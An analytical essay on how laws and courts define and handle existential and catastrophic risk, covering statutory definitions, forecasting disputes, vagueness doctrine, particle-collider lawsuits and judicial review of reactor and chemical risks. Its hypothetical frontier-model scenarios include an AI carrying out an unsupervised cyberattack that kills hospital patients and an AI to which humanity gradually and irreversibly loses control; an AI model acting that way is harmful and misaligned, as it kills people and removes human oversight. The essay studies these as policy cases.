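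| Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Harm to health, safety, rights or society | Significant impact on the EU market | Actual or "reasonably foreseeable" | The most capable general-purpose models | None | Duties to assess and reduce the risk, with fines |
| Postericide (McKinnon) | Near extinction | Humanity | Above a minimal level | Intentional or reckless conduct | None | International prosecution |
| Superintelligence (Sanders–Casar bill, capability test) | Destruction or disempowerment | Humanity | None, since the ability is enough | An AI system | None | Up to 20 years in prison |
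| Existential risk (Ord, the wider sense) | Loss of long-term potential | Humanity | No minimum | Any | The harm must be lasting | None |

Extinction is one of the more clearly defined harms in the table, certainly clearer than a setback to civilization. It has some odd borderline cases, but the serious difficulties are with probability, proof and cause.

### How many survivors there can be

Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction literally, as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, so a population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct. If a virus made everyone on Earth infertile, some people would still be alive seventy years later, but the 2022 Act would cover the infertility as "an outcome that would result in human extinction".

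In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity that defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants were experts on the various threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

A minimum number of survivors is easy to write into a law, but it is a poor guide to whether humanity will survive. Four thousand healthy young adults living in one valley with seeds and tools probably have better prospects than 20,000 people scattered across six continents in groups of ten. McKinnon's test, based on whether a process is driving humanity to extinction, handles both cases better, but someone has to predict what will happen to the survivors.

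For most legal purposes, it hardly matters whether the threshold for extinction is zero or 5,000 survivors, because nobody can estimate the chance of either outcome precisely enough to distinguish them. Both definitions also exclude a disaster that leaves 10,000 people alive, or one in every 800,000. That disaster would be a global catastrophe, a category whose thresholds vary far more. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, cites one proposal of 10 million deaths and another of 10% of the world's population, about 80 times as many.

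Schubert, Caviola and Faber (*The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 2019) asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity with one that killed everyone. Respondents thought extinction should be prevented, but they generally did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. More of them found it uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. A legislature that gives extinction its own category is therefore relying on an argument about the distant future that many voters haven't considered.

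It is also unclear who counts as human. *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, an essay on Ord's definitions, interprets them as covering the potential of humanity's descendants, who may not be *Homo sapiens*. Suppose that over the next 500 years everyone chose to become a digital mind and lived happily. Humanity would be extinct under a literal reading of the 2022 Act, but no catastrophe would have occurred under the essay's interpretation. RAND allowed for this dispute by reading the Act broadly, but Congress could settle it by limiting "humanity" to living members of the species. That would leave little out of a report that looks 30 years ahead.

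### The missing minimum probability

The 2022 definition requires only a "potential" for extinction, and the surrounding text in the U.S. Code suggests that a very small potential is enough. The next definition, of global catastrophic risk, uses "risk" instead, and the one after that refers to threats of "varying likelihood". US courts usually presume that different words in the same statute have different meanings, so a judge would have little reason to read a minimum probability into "potential".

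Unless it sets a minimum potential to contribute to extinction, the definition covers almost anything. Someone could use a web browser to look up the genome of a virus, alter the virus in a laboratory and release it, so web browsers have some potential to contribute to extinction, as do DNA synthesizers and passenger aircraft.

The obvious fix is to set a numerical limit on the risk, but people disagree about what it should be. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper about the safety of physics experiments, says people are unlikely to agree clearly on a level, such as $10^{-20}$, below which the risk of catastrophe is negligible.

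Ordinary safety standards give an impractical answer. Suppose a regulator accepts technologies that kill one person a year on average. For a technology whose only danger is killing all eight billion people at once, the equivalent limit is an annual probability of

$$\frac{1}{8\times10^{9}} \approx 1.3\times10^{-10}.$$

Nobody can tell whether an AI system is above or below one in eight billion.

Forecasters disagree even about much larger probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. If a law covered only risks of at least 1% by 2100, AI would qualify by the experts' median but not by the superforecasters'. The two groups' medians for 2030 were 0.02% and 0.0001%, a 200-fold difference. These forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how much careful people can disagree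 than of how dangerous AI is now.

Experts and superforecasters also seem to disagree more about extinction than about deaths in general. Clancy (2024) used the tournament's forecasts in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* to estimate annual risks from advanced biotechnology. The experts' estimate was 20 times the superforecasters' for the risk of death, and 140 times for the risk of extinction. A legislature that used extinction as its test would be relying on the outcome its advisers disagree about most.

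Even a fairly arbitrary limit may still be worth writing down. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* warns that when scientists defend an experiment because its risk "appears fairly low", without comparing that risk to an existing threshold, people may reasonably suspect that the scientists had already made up their minds. Setting a limit beforehand makes it harder for a company or agency to assess a risk and then call it acceptable no matter how large it is.

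### Proving something that has never happened

Nobody would be left to enforce a law against causing human extinction once it had happened, so the legal test has to assess future risk without past cases to learn from.

The tournament's organizers ran into the same problem. Clancy explains that they offered prizes for accurate answers to questions about 2024 and 2030, and for some questions also rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Those predictions show whether someone understands expert opinion, but not whether that opinion is right. A judge hearing testimony on the chance of extinction would have much the same difficulty telling whether the experts were right.

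The testimony would also have to cover a long chain of events. Sienicki and Sienicki break one kind of AI catastrophe into six transitions: a hazardous process has real effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, civilization suffers a catastrophe, efforts at preservation or recovery fail, and the outcome becomes permanent. They argue that each transition needs its own evidence. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, is evidence about the early steps, but not about whether people on remote islands would survive a global catastrophe.

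Small disagreements about each step become large ones over the whole chain. If an expert for the defense gives each of the six transitions a probability of one in ten, assuming the previous ones have happened, the chance of extinction by this route is one in a million. If the other side's expert gives each a probability of one in three, it is

$$\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{6} \approx \frac{1}{729}.$$

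The second figure is about 1,400 times the first, although neither expert made an obviously unreasonable assumption. Combining several routes to extinction would add more disagreements.

### Extinction by way of smaller disasters

An engineered pandemic that eventually killed everyone would probably kill its first 51 people within days, which would be enough to trigger a law that applies to disasters with more than 50 deaths. Most routes to extinction similarly include earlier disasters that a casualty-based law would cover.

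Any event that kills everyone also kills more than 50 people. So if a company keeps the chance of an incident with more than 50 deaths below one in 10,000, the chance of extinction through a single incident is below one in 10,000 too. The company can comply with a casualty limit without resolving the disputes about islands, bunkers or recovery.

This argument works less well for real laws, which specify the cause of the harm as well as the number of casualties. SB 53, for example, would not cover most of Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" catastrophes, in which small disruptions add up over time.

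An extinction test would in principle cover a catastrophe that built up from many small disruptions, if it killed everyone, but the test would be hard to use against anyone. If forty companies had each slightly weakened banks, newspapers and power grids, a court would have to decide how much of the eventual risk of extinction each had caused. A regulator could more easily act on the individual disruptions.

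### What people understand by "existential risk"

Judges interpreting a statute often begin with the ordinary meaning of its words, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). They may then look at the surrounding text, established presumptions about how to read statutes, the legislative history, and how officials have applied or will apply the law.

A statutory definition normally overrides a term's ordinary meaning, so judges applying the 2022 Act would have to interpret only words such as "potential" and "extinction". But the Act's definitions apply only "in this part" of the Code. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't define its phrase "existential risks to humanity", and a court would not have to use the 2022 definition.

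The legal scholars Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter studied the phrase in *The ordinary meaning of existential risk*, a paper in the 2022 annual report of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group that uses law to reduce such risks. The report describes the research question as how people "ordinarily understand and use" the term, and what this could mean for lawmakers. If most people think only of extinction, the phrase in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would mean about the same as the 2022 definition, but it would cover much more if they also think of permanent tyranny. The words "to humanity" in the bill rule out looser uses, such as when journalists call a new competitor an existential threat to a company.

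Lawyers who work on existential risk tend to define the term more broadly than Congress did in 2022. Bliss (2024), in *Existential Advocacy*, includes "irreversible trajectories of human suffering" as well as extinction. A judge who treated "existential risk" as a technical term could therefore adopt this broader meaning.

Even a good survey of what "existential risk" means in conversation might not settle what it means in a statute. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023) reports five studies with 4,365 participants, who regularly took terms in a law to have technical legal meanings instead of everyday ones. People who associate the phrase with human extinction might still assume that Congress had an expert definition in mind, so the safest course for a drafter is to define the term.

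### When vagueness makes a law unenforceable

US courts refuse to enforce a law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that police and prosecutors can apply it as they please. Judges are strictest with criminal laws. They tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses, which can hire lawyers and ask the regulator what a rule means. Requiring proof that the defendant acted knowingly can also help a vague law survive a legal challenge.

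In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for certain crimes, including any that involved "conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk, and the law did not define how much risk was enough. The Court found that these two uncertainties together made the provision too vague.

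A crime of creating a "potential" for human extinction would have both defects. Prosecutors would have to imagine how a product might lead to extinction, and the law would set no minimum probability or even require that the potential be "serious". Replacing "potential" with "substantial risk" would help, since the Court in *Johnson* did not doubt laws that apply such a standard to a defendant's actual conduct.

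In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is too vague when it is unclear which fact the prosecution must prove, not merely because the fact is hard to prove. A threshold of "fewer than 5,000 people alive" is clear, even if it would be hard to show that a company's model was likely to reduce the population that far. A legislature could therefore write a crime of endangering humanity that survived a vagueness challenge but never led to a conviction.

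None of this threatens the 2022 Act, because the Act imposes no penalties. SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material" is also fairly safe, since the law imposes civil penalties on companies that should be able to get good legal advice.

### Three AI systems under four definitions

Suppose that large companies have built three frontier models, and that everyone somehow knows the risks:

- System A has a one in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction in a single incident, and poses no other danger.
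- System B has a one in ten chance of carrying out a cyberattack on hospitals, without human oversight, that kills 60 people.
- System C kills nobody. Governments and companies gradually hand it so many decisions that people lose control of their future and cannot get it back.

| | 2022 Act | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Ord's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Existential risk | Catastrophic risk if one in 10,000 is "material" | Probably a systemic risk | Existential risk |
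| System B | Neither kind of risk | Catastrophic risk | Probably a systemic risk | Not an existential risk |
| System C | Possibly a global catastrophic risk | Not a catastrophic risk | Probably a systemic risk | Existential risk |

System A is the most dangerous by expected deaths, with 800,000 compared with six for System B. It is also the only one that clearly meets the 2022 definition of existential risk, but meeting that definition places no duty on its developer. Under SB 53, if the incident involves conduct on the law's list, coverage depends on whether the risk is "material". In cases about misleading investors, US courts decide whether an event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. System A's risk would easily qualify by that method, but a company that considered only the probability could conclude that the risk was not material.

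In the EU, the developer would have to argue that a one in 10,000 chance of extinction was not "reasonably foreseeable", which would be difficult if its own staff had calculated it. If it had signed the Code of Practice, it would have to assess the risk anyway if the danger came from loss of control, and then decide whether one in 10,000 was acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how to decide that.

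System B fits SB 53's definition almost exactly, because 60 deaths exceed the threshold and a one in ten chance is clearly material. Its developer could still release it if the company's own framework allowed it. It is less clear whether System B meets the EU definition, since 60 deaths at a few hospitals may not have a significant impact on the EU market. But large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks are one of the Code's four named risks, and other customers could presumably use the same model to carry out more of these attacks.

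The gap between the American laws and Ord's definition is largest for System C. Without deaths, injuries or property damage, System C poses no catastrophic risk under SB 53. It might count as a global catastrophic risk under the 2022 Act, if officials accept that a gradual loss of control is one of the "events or incidents" its definition covers.

The EU definition covers harm to society as a whole, so it probably includes System C. The Code's description of loss of control fits System C less well, because engineers might be able to shut it down at any time, even though the governments that depend on it would never let them.

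Ord's definition covers System C because the loss is permanent. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's explanation that most of humanity's potential must be gone, though Ord leaves the exact threshold vague. However, Kasirzadeh quotes Ord describing a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In System C, that event would be the moment when people could no longer reverse the handover, and it might go unnoticed.

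### Whether substitutes are good enough

Most of these problems go away if legislatures use the extinction definition only to direct studies and set priorities. A 140-fold disagreement between forecasters is quite informative in a budget debate, though a court would be unable to use it to reach a verdict. Legislatures can then base companies' duties on measurable things, such as casualties, computing power or a model's performance in tests.

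One objection to these substitutes is that they give the same legal label to very different disasters. A risk limit of one in 10,000 might be reasonable for an incident that kills 60 people, where it allows an expected 0.006 deaths, but for extinction it allows an expected 800,000. A casualty threshold covers extinction, but it gives a company no reason to take more care to avoid killing everyone than to avoid killing 60 people.

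This could affect how companies spend money. Suppose a company sells System A and System B and can afford to repair only one. Repairing System B would cut its chance of an attack from 10% to 1%, which saves 5.4 lives on average. Repairing System A would halve its chance of causing extinction, which saves 400,000 lives on average. If the company's lawyers have concluded that System A's risk is not material, SB 53 gives the company a reason to repair System B.

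System A is an artificial example, because a model that could kill everyone could almost certainly kill 60 people too. For realistic models, a law like SB 53 would usually apply to the company, though it might still encourage the wrong repair. System C is a better example of what the substitutes miss, but replacing them with the 2022 definition would not help, because that definition also excludes System C.

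The better solution is to keep measurable duties and make them stricter as the possible harm increases. A law could allow a one in 1,000 chance of an incident that kills 60 people, but require far stronger evidence of safety from any company whose model could plausibly kill a billion. Legislators could also require large developers to publish their estimates of the chance that a model will cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control, or explain why they cannot give one. The estimates would be unreliable, and companies would have an incentive to understate them. But no penalty would depend on the figure, so the law would not need to set a minimum probability. The developers of Systems A and C would then have to disclose the dangers that SB 53 might let them ignore.

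## Lawsuits to stop particle colliders

Several people have asked courts to stop physics experiments they believed could destroy the Earth. None succeeded, and no court held a trial on the physics. But the judges had to consider how likely a catastrophe must be before a court will act, a question most of the statutes leave open.

The best-known cases concern the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometer ring of magnets under the French-Swiss border. CERN, a European intergovernmental laboratory, designed it to collide protons at seven times the energy of its nearest rival. Under some theories of gravity, such collisions could create microscopic black holes. Physicists generally expected these to evaporate at once if they appeared at all, but the plaintiffs feared that one might survive, settle inside the Earth and grow.

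### Sancho v. US Department of Energy

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and two US government agencies in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii. The court's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) lists three disasters they feared: a black hole; a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would turn the rest of the planet into the same matter; and a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that might set off a different runaway reaction.

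No US law sets safety standards for colliders, so the plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a study of environmental effects before any "major Federal action". The legal scholar Eric Johnson points out in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that even a complete victory would only have paused the project while the government wrote the study.

The plaintiffs filed affidavits and acknowledged that scientists had competing theories about what the collisions would do. The government submitted CERN's safety report, which found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter. Three physicists, including the Nobel laureates Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, also filed a brief. Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode* notes that opponents had made much the same claims against the older Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long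 Island.

Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September without assessing any of this evidence, because the US role in the project was too small to count as a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million of a construction cost of at least $5.84 billion, had helped build 38 of about 1,890 magnets, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor also rejected a claim based on the European precautionary principle, which no treaty or statute had made part of US law.

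Judge Gillmor did not ridicule the plaintiffs, and wrote that "this extremely complex debate is of concern to more than just the physicists". But she considered it a policy disagreement that belonged in politics. She did not decide whether the plaintiffs had standing, whether they had sued too late, or whether the court could still have done anything useful.

Wagner appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Hawaii and the western states. In August 2010 the court ruled that he lacked standing. It wrote in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that an injury requires a "credible threat of harm", and that Wagner had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences". In 2022 Congress used the same word, "potential", to define existential risk, so a danger can meet that definition without giving anyone the right to sue over it.

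Wagner would have lost even with better evidence of danger. CERN controlled the collider and the US government did not, so the government's failure to write an environmental study would not have caused the Earth's destruction. Nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, and an order against the US agencies would not have stopped the experiments.

The decision is three pages long and does not bind later courts. The court did not say how probable a disaster must be to count as a credible threat, or whether the required probability depends on how many people would die.

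### How large a chance of harm US courts require

The Supreme Court has not set a minimum probability for standing either. Its strictest wording comes from *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law. They argued that the government was reasonably likely to intercept their communications with people abroad. The Court held, five to four, that this was not enough, and that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' fears depended on a chain of guesses, including whom the government would target and whether a special court would approve.

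Not even Wagner thought the end of the world was certainly impending. But the Court accepted in a footnote to *Clapper* that a "substantial risk" has sometimes been enough for standing, and it has since treated this as an alternative test. It is unclear whether a risk can be substantial because the harm is enormous, or only because the probability is fairly high.

The Supreme Court was more generous to the plaintiff in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), when it allowed the state to sue the federal government for declining to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Court described the risk of catastrophic harm as one that, "though remote, is nevertheless real". Collider opponents could quote that phrase, but Massachusetts had a much better case. It was already losing coastline to the sea, its evidence of this was uncontested, and the Court gave it special consideration because it was a state.

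The most useful precedent for suing over a small probability of harm is *NRDC v. EPA*, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2006. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged a rule that allowed continued production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule exposed each person to about a one in 200,000 lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer. The court first dismissed the case for lack of standing. After a rehearing, it found standing because NRDC had nearly half a million members, two to four of whom would probably get cancer as a result of the rule.

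That reasoning doesn't carry over to extinction. If 500,000 members each have an independent one in 200,000 chance of cancer, the chance that at least one of them gets it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{200{,}000}\right)^{500{,}000} \approx 0.92.$$

If a collider has a one in 200,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths among the members is the same, 2.5, but either all of them die or none do. The chance that at least one member is harmed is still one in 200,000, so a larger group has no better claim to standing than one person.

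Courts have since become more skeptical of statistical arguments even for ordinary risks. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit required a "substantial probability" of harm in a case about tire safety. In 2009 the Supreme Court refused to assume that a government policy would hurt some member of an environmental group just because the group was large.

Collider opponents would do best under an older D.C. Circuit decision, *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), which held that the more drastic an injury is, the smaller the increase in its probability needs to be to establish standing. However, that case was about forest fires, a danger everyone agrees is real.

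The US government also argued in *Sancho* that the alleged injury was not "concrete and particularized", a requirement that normally excludes complaints about matters that affect the whole public equally. This objection is weak against an extinction claim, because the plaintiff's own death would harm the plaintiff personally, and the Supreme Court said in the Massachusetts case that a harm can count even if many people share it.

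### The cases in Europe

A Swiss suit failed because CERN's treaties with its host countries give it immunity from their courts. A German woman living in Zurich therefore sued her own government. She argued that, in the worst case, the planet had less than five years left, and she wanted Germany, a member of CERN, to press for a limit on the collider's energy until experiments or observations disproved the danger.

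Two lower courts ruled against a German woman who feared that a particle collider would end the world, and in February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) declined to hear her complaint. The court said she had failed to offer a "coherent account of how her fears would come about", as translated in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

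The German court went much further than the American courts in defining what a government owes its citizens. The German constitution protects the right to life, and the court held that the greater the danger to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Current science must rule out, for practical purposes, any apocalyptic consequences of a scientific project. If experts seriously discuss such an outcome, or cannot fully exclude it, the state must take precautions and stop anything it is doing to create the risk.

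But this duty applies only if the complainant first describes a plausible way for the disaster to happen. The woman had relied partly on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or worked out in theory. The court held that the size of the feared harm did not excuse her from explaining how it could happen. Otherwise, anyone could block any research project by inventing a catastrophe, and officials could not tell relevant warnings from prophecies.

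The judges held that the government must consider all defensible scientific views, but that courts may not settle a scientific controversy in its place, so they did not assess the physics themselves. They found that the government had met its duty by relying on the majority of physicists, who considered the disaster scenarios refuted. As far as the court could tell from the documents, even the minority claimed only that nobody had disproved the scenarios. The court left open whether Germany has to protect people from an international organization to which it belongs.

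This is a better approach than the Ninth Circuit's, because it lets a court consider how severe the harm would be without accepting every claim of disaster. Its weakness is that it requires science to rule out a disaster "for practical purposes" without giving a number. A physicist might dismiss a one-in-a-million risk that other people would find intolerable.

Opponents also applied to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the experiments threatened the right to life. They asked for interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent irreparable harm while a case is pending. Johnson reports that the court refused in August 2008 in a brief email that gave no reasons. The refusal therefore does not show how the court viewed the evidence, or whether it thought the right to life covers such a risk.

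### When the safety calculation is itself wrong

Judges in these cases could rely on experts who put the danger at or near zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists have published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, mentioned a probability of less than $10^{-40}$ in a talk.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a figure at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The argument may not be, because the theory is wrong, the model leaves something out or someone made an arithmetic mistake. If $X$ is the disaster and $q$ is the chance that the argument is flawed, the full probability is

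$$P(X)=(1-q)\,P(X\mid \text{sound})+q\,P(X\mid \text{flawed}).$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in 10,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. Then

$$P(X)\approx 10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times10^{-4}\approx 10^{-7},$$

or about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Replacing one in a billion with Mangano's $10^{-40}$ would hardly change the answer.

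One in 10,000 is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Journals in one large medical database retracted about six papers per 100,000, and a statistical model suggests that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists have also made mistakes when lives were at stake. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because its designers had overlooked a reaction in part of the fuel. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

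Ord and colleagues also cite an influential estimate for the RHIC collider, which put the risk from strange matter below one in 500 million per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk being estimated.

They then ask what would make the LHC's risk acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. They see no good reason to assume that it is, and conclude that CERN's report should not settle whether the collider is safe.

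The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows the chance of disaster if the report is flawed. A flawed proof can still have a true conclusion, so that chance could be very small. If it is one in 1,000, the total chance of disaster is one in ten million, but if it is one in a billion, the total is the same as in the report. A judge who used the formula would therefore get an answer that depended mostly on a guess, though the formula would at least show that "one in a billion" implies more certainty than experts usually have.

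One objection to the formula is that it could prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism for this, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. In practice, their reply is close to the German court's rule that a warning needs a coherent explanation.

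### The evidence from cosmic rays

The physicists' best reply is that similar collisions have long occurred in nature without destroying the Earth. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many with more energy than the LHC can produce. According to a German explainer from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), it would take about a million LHC experiments to match the number of such collisions on Earth alone over billions of years.

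The evidence from cosmic rays is persuasive because it doesn't depend on knowing how black holes behave. But it has a gap, because anything dangerous that a cosmic ray created would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas the LHC's beams collide head-on and could leave something slow enough to stay.

Mangano and another physicist, Steven Giddings, addressed the gap in a 2008 paper that became the basis of CERN's safety case. Their argument has three parts:

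1. Several physical theories imply that microscopic black holes would evaporate almost immediately.
2. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so its survival would show that they are harmless.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would in some scenarios grow too slowly to matter before the planet's natural end. In the others, they would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast ones. Astronomers see such stars that are far too old for this to be true.

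Ord and colleagues accept that the three parts together are much stronger than any one alone, because a disaster requires all three to fail. If each had a one in 100 chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But the same two people wrote all three parts, so the errors may not be independent.

The observations could also be wrong. The safety argument relied on eight white dwarfs, and Johnson found that Giddings and Mangano cited a single astronomical paper for five of them.

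In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a subtler problem with using the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving Earth whether such disasters were rare or common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The problem hardly affects the evidence from white dwarfs, because people would still be here to notice if distant stars kept disappearing.

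Altogether, this is strong evidence that the LHC is safe. The collider has also run, with long breaks, since the German decision in 2010, well beyond the five years that the complainant feared. That rules out only the faster scenarios, because in others a black hole could grow unnoticed for much longer.

### How a judge could examine the experts

A judge cannot check a paper like Giddings and Mangano's, and the hearing on a preliminary injunction (an order stopping an activity until trial) may take place within days of the suit. Johnson explains that the usual legal tests for expert testimony do not help much. Courts consider whether a theory is testable, but the plaintiffs wanted to prevent the test. Courts also consider whether the scientific community generally accepts the theory, which does not help when the complaint is about that community's judgment. Johnson also rejects cost-benefit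 formulas, because the result depends on the price assigned to humanity.

Johnson proposes that judges examine how the scientists reached their conclusion instead of whether it is correct. They would look for four kinds of weakness:

- **Theory.** New and fast-changing theories deserve less trust. In 1999 physicists said that colliders could not make black holes in the foreseeable future. In 2003 they said that any black holes would evaporate. By 2008 CERN no longer wanted to rely on evaporation alone.
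- **Workmanship.** Long and complex arguments with many assumptions are more likely to contain mistakes.
- **Group psychology.** People who have spent careers on a machine may find it hard to believe that it is dangerous, and colleagues may discourage doubts.
- **Bias.** The assessors may gain from a particular answer.

A court could investigate all four with its ordinary tools, such as questioning witnesses under oath and demanding internal documents.

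Johnson worries most about bias. He imagines a drug company that relied on a safety review by five of its own employees, who in turn relied on research by another employee and a scientist about to take up a visiting position there. This would be a scandal, but CERN assessed the LHC in roughly the same way. Outside experts are hard to find, because most particle physicists depend on such machines for their work. A physicist with private doubts also has little reason to voice them, since they would be ridiculed if nothing happened and nobody would survive to admit they were right if the world ended.

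The critics also have an interest, since they fear for their lives, but the physicists' interest may affect how much risk they accept on everyone else's behalf. Four physicists who reviewed RHIC calculated that, under one set of assumptions, the chance of catastrophe was below one in 5,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". This was an upper limit, not an estimate, but few people outside physics would have found it comfortable. After Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, criticized their reasoning, the four lowered the limit to one in 50,000 and stopped judging what risk was acceptable.

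Johnson does not say that a court should have stopped the LHC, and thinks a disaster is very unlikely. But almost every large scientific project would look bad under Johnson's approach. Big laboratories are close-knit, have spent a lot of money and employ most of the people who understand the work. Scientists who change their safety arguments could equally be responding to criticism. If such signs were enough to raise "serious questions", the standard Johnson has in mind for an injunction, then anyone who claimed that an experiment could cause extinction would get an injunction, because no delay to an experiment is as bad as the end of the world.

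Legal precedent also gives Johnson less support than he suggests. His main example is a 1946 case in which a railroad wanted to stop mining that might cause a landslide onto its tracks. The appeals court sided with the railroad, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But the judges knew that mining could make a mountainside slip, while the collider plaintiffs had yet to show that the disaster they feared was physically possible. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court also required anyone seeking a preliminary injunction to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A one in ten million chance of extinction would not meet that test on any ordinary reading.

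Johnson's questions would be more useful before a project starts, when a government can still choose who assesses it. Kent recommended studying the danger well in advance, with help from experts who have no stake in the experiment. Ord and colleagues suggest a "blue" team to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team to try to show that the experiment is dangerous, with each criticizing the other's work. A judge could then ask whether anyone independent had looked for flaws in the assessment, which requires much less knowledge of physics than finding them.

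## Nuclear reactors and toxic chemicals: how courts review regulators on small risks

The opponents of particle colliders had to persuade a judge that the danger was real. When a regulator has already assessed the danger, the court only has to review that assessment. In the leading cases on reactors, chemicals and antibiotics, regulators usually won when they had examined the risk, and the two that lost had tried to avoid examining it.

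| Case | Risk | Number before the court | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalkar (Germany, 1978) | Accident at a plutonium reactor | The court set none | Best possible protection, up to the limits of "practical reason" | Licensing law upheld |
| Benzene (US, 1980) | Leukemia among workers | At most two deaths per 30,000 workers every six years | The regulator must show a "significant" risk | Regulator lost |
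| Baltimore Gas (US, 1983) | Leaks from buried nuclear waste | Zero | The regulator must consider and disclose the uncertainty | Regulator won |
| Pfizer (EU, 2002) | Antibiotic resistance spreading from farm animals to people | None | Adequate scientific support | Ban upheld |
| Mothers for Peace (US, 2006) | Terrorist attack on stored reactor fuel | None | The regulator may not refuse outright to study it | Regulator lost |
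| New Jersey v. NRC (US, 2009) | Attack on a reactor from the air | None | A reasonably close causal link | Regulator won |

### Kalkar and the risk that citizens must bear

In December 1972, German authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more plutonium than it uses, at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. In 1977 an appeals court in Münster concluded that the licensing law was unconstitutional insofar as it covered fast breeders, according to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, an abstract of its decision. The judges thought parliament should have set more specific criteria for such a consequential technology. The case then went to Germany's Constitutional Court.

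In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a nuclear power law that required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology" but set no numerical limit. The court reasoned that rigid rules would soon fall behind the science and make people less safe. It also read the law as requiring accidents to be as unlikely as possible, and less likely the worse the harm they could cause. The court applied the same principle in the collider case, and Huber's *Risk Decisions in German Constitutional and Administrative Law* describes a similar rule in German police law.

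But the court did not require zero risk. It reasoned that a demand for absolute safety would "ban every governmental authorisation of the use of technology" (quoted in Winter 2013, *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*). Operators must take precautions until "practical reason" rules out an accident. The court considered the remaining risk "socially adequate" and held that everyone has to bear it.

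The standard of practical reason has no numerical threshold, but Winter reports that it was commonly understood to require a probability below about one in a million per reactor per year for the worst accident, a core meltdown with a leak in the containment. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined 14,000 years or so. If the probability had been one in a million for all of them, the chance of at least one such accident would have been about 1.4%, yet there had been two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Neither plant was German, so this doesn't refute the German figure. But according to Winter, German regulators accepted after Chernobyl that such accidents were more likely than they had thought.

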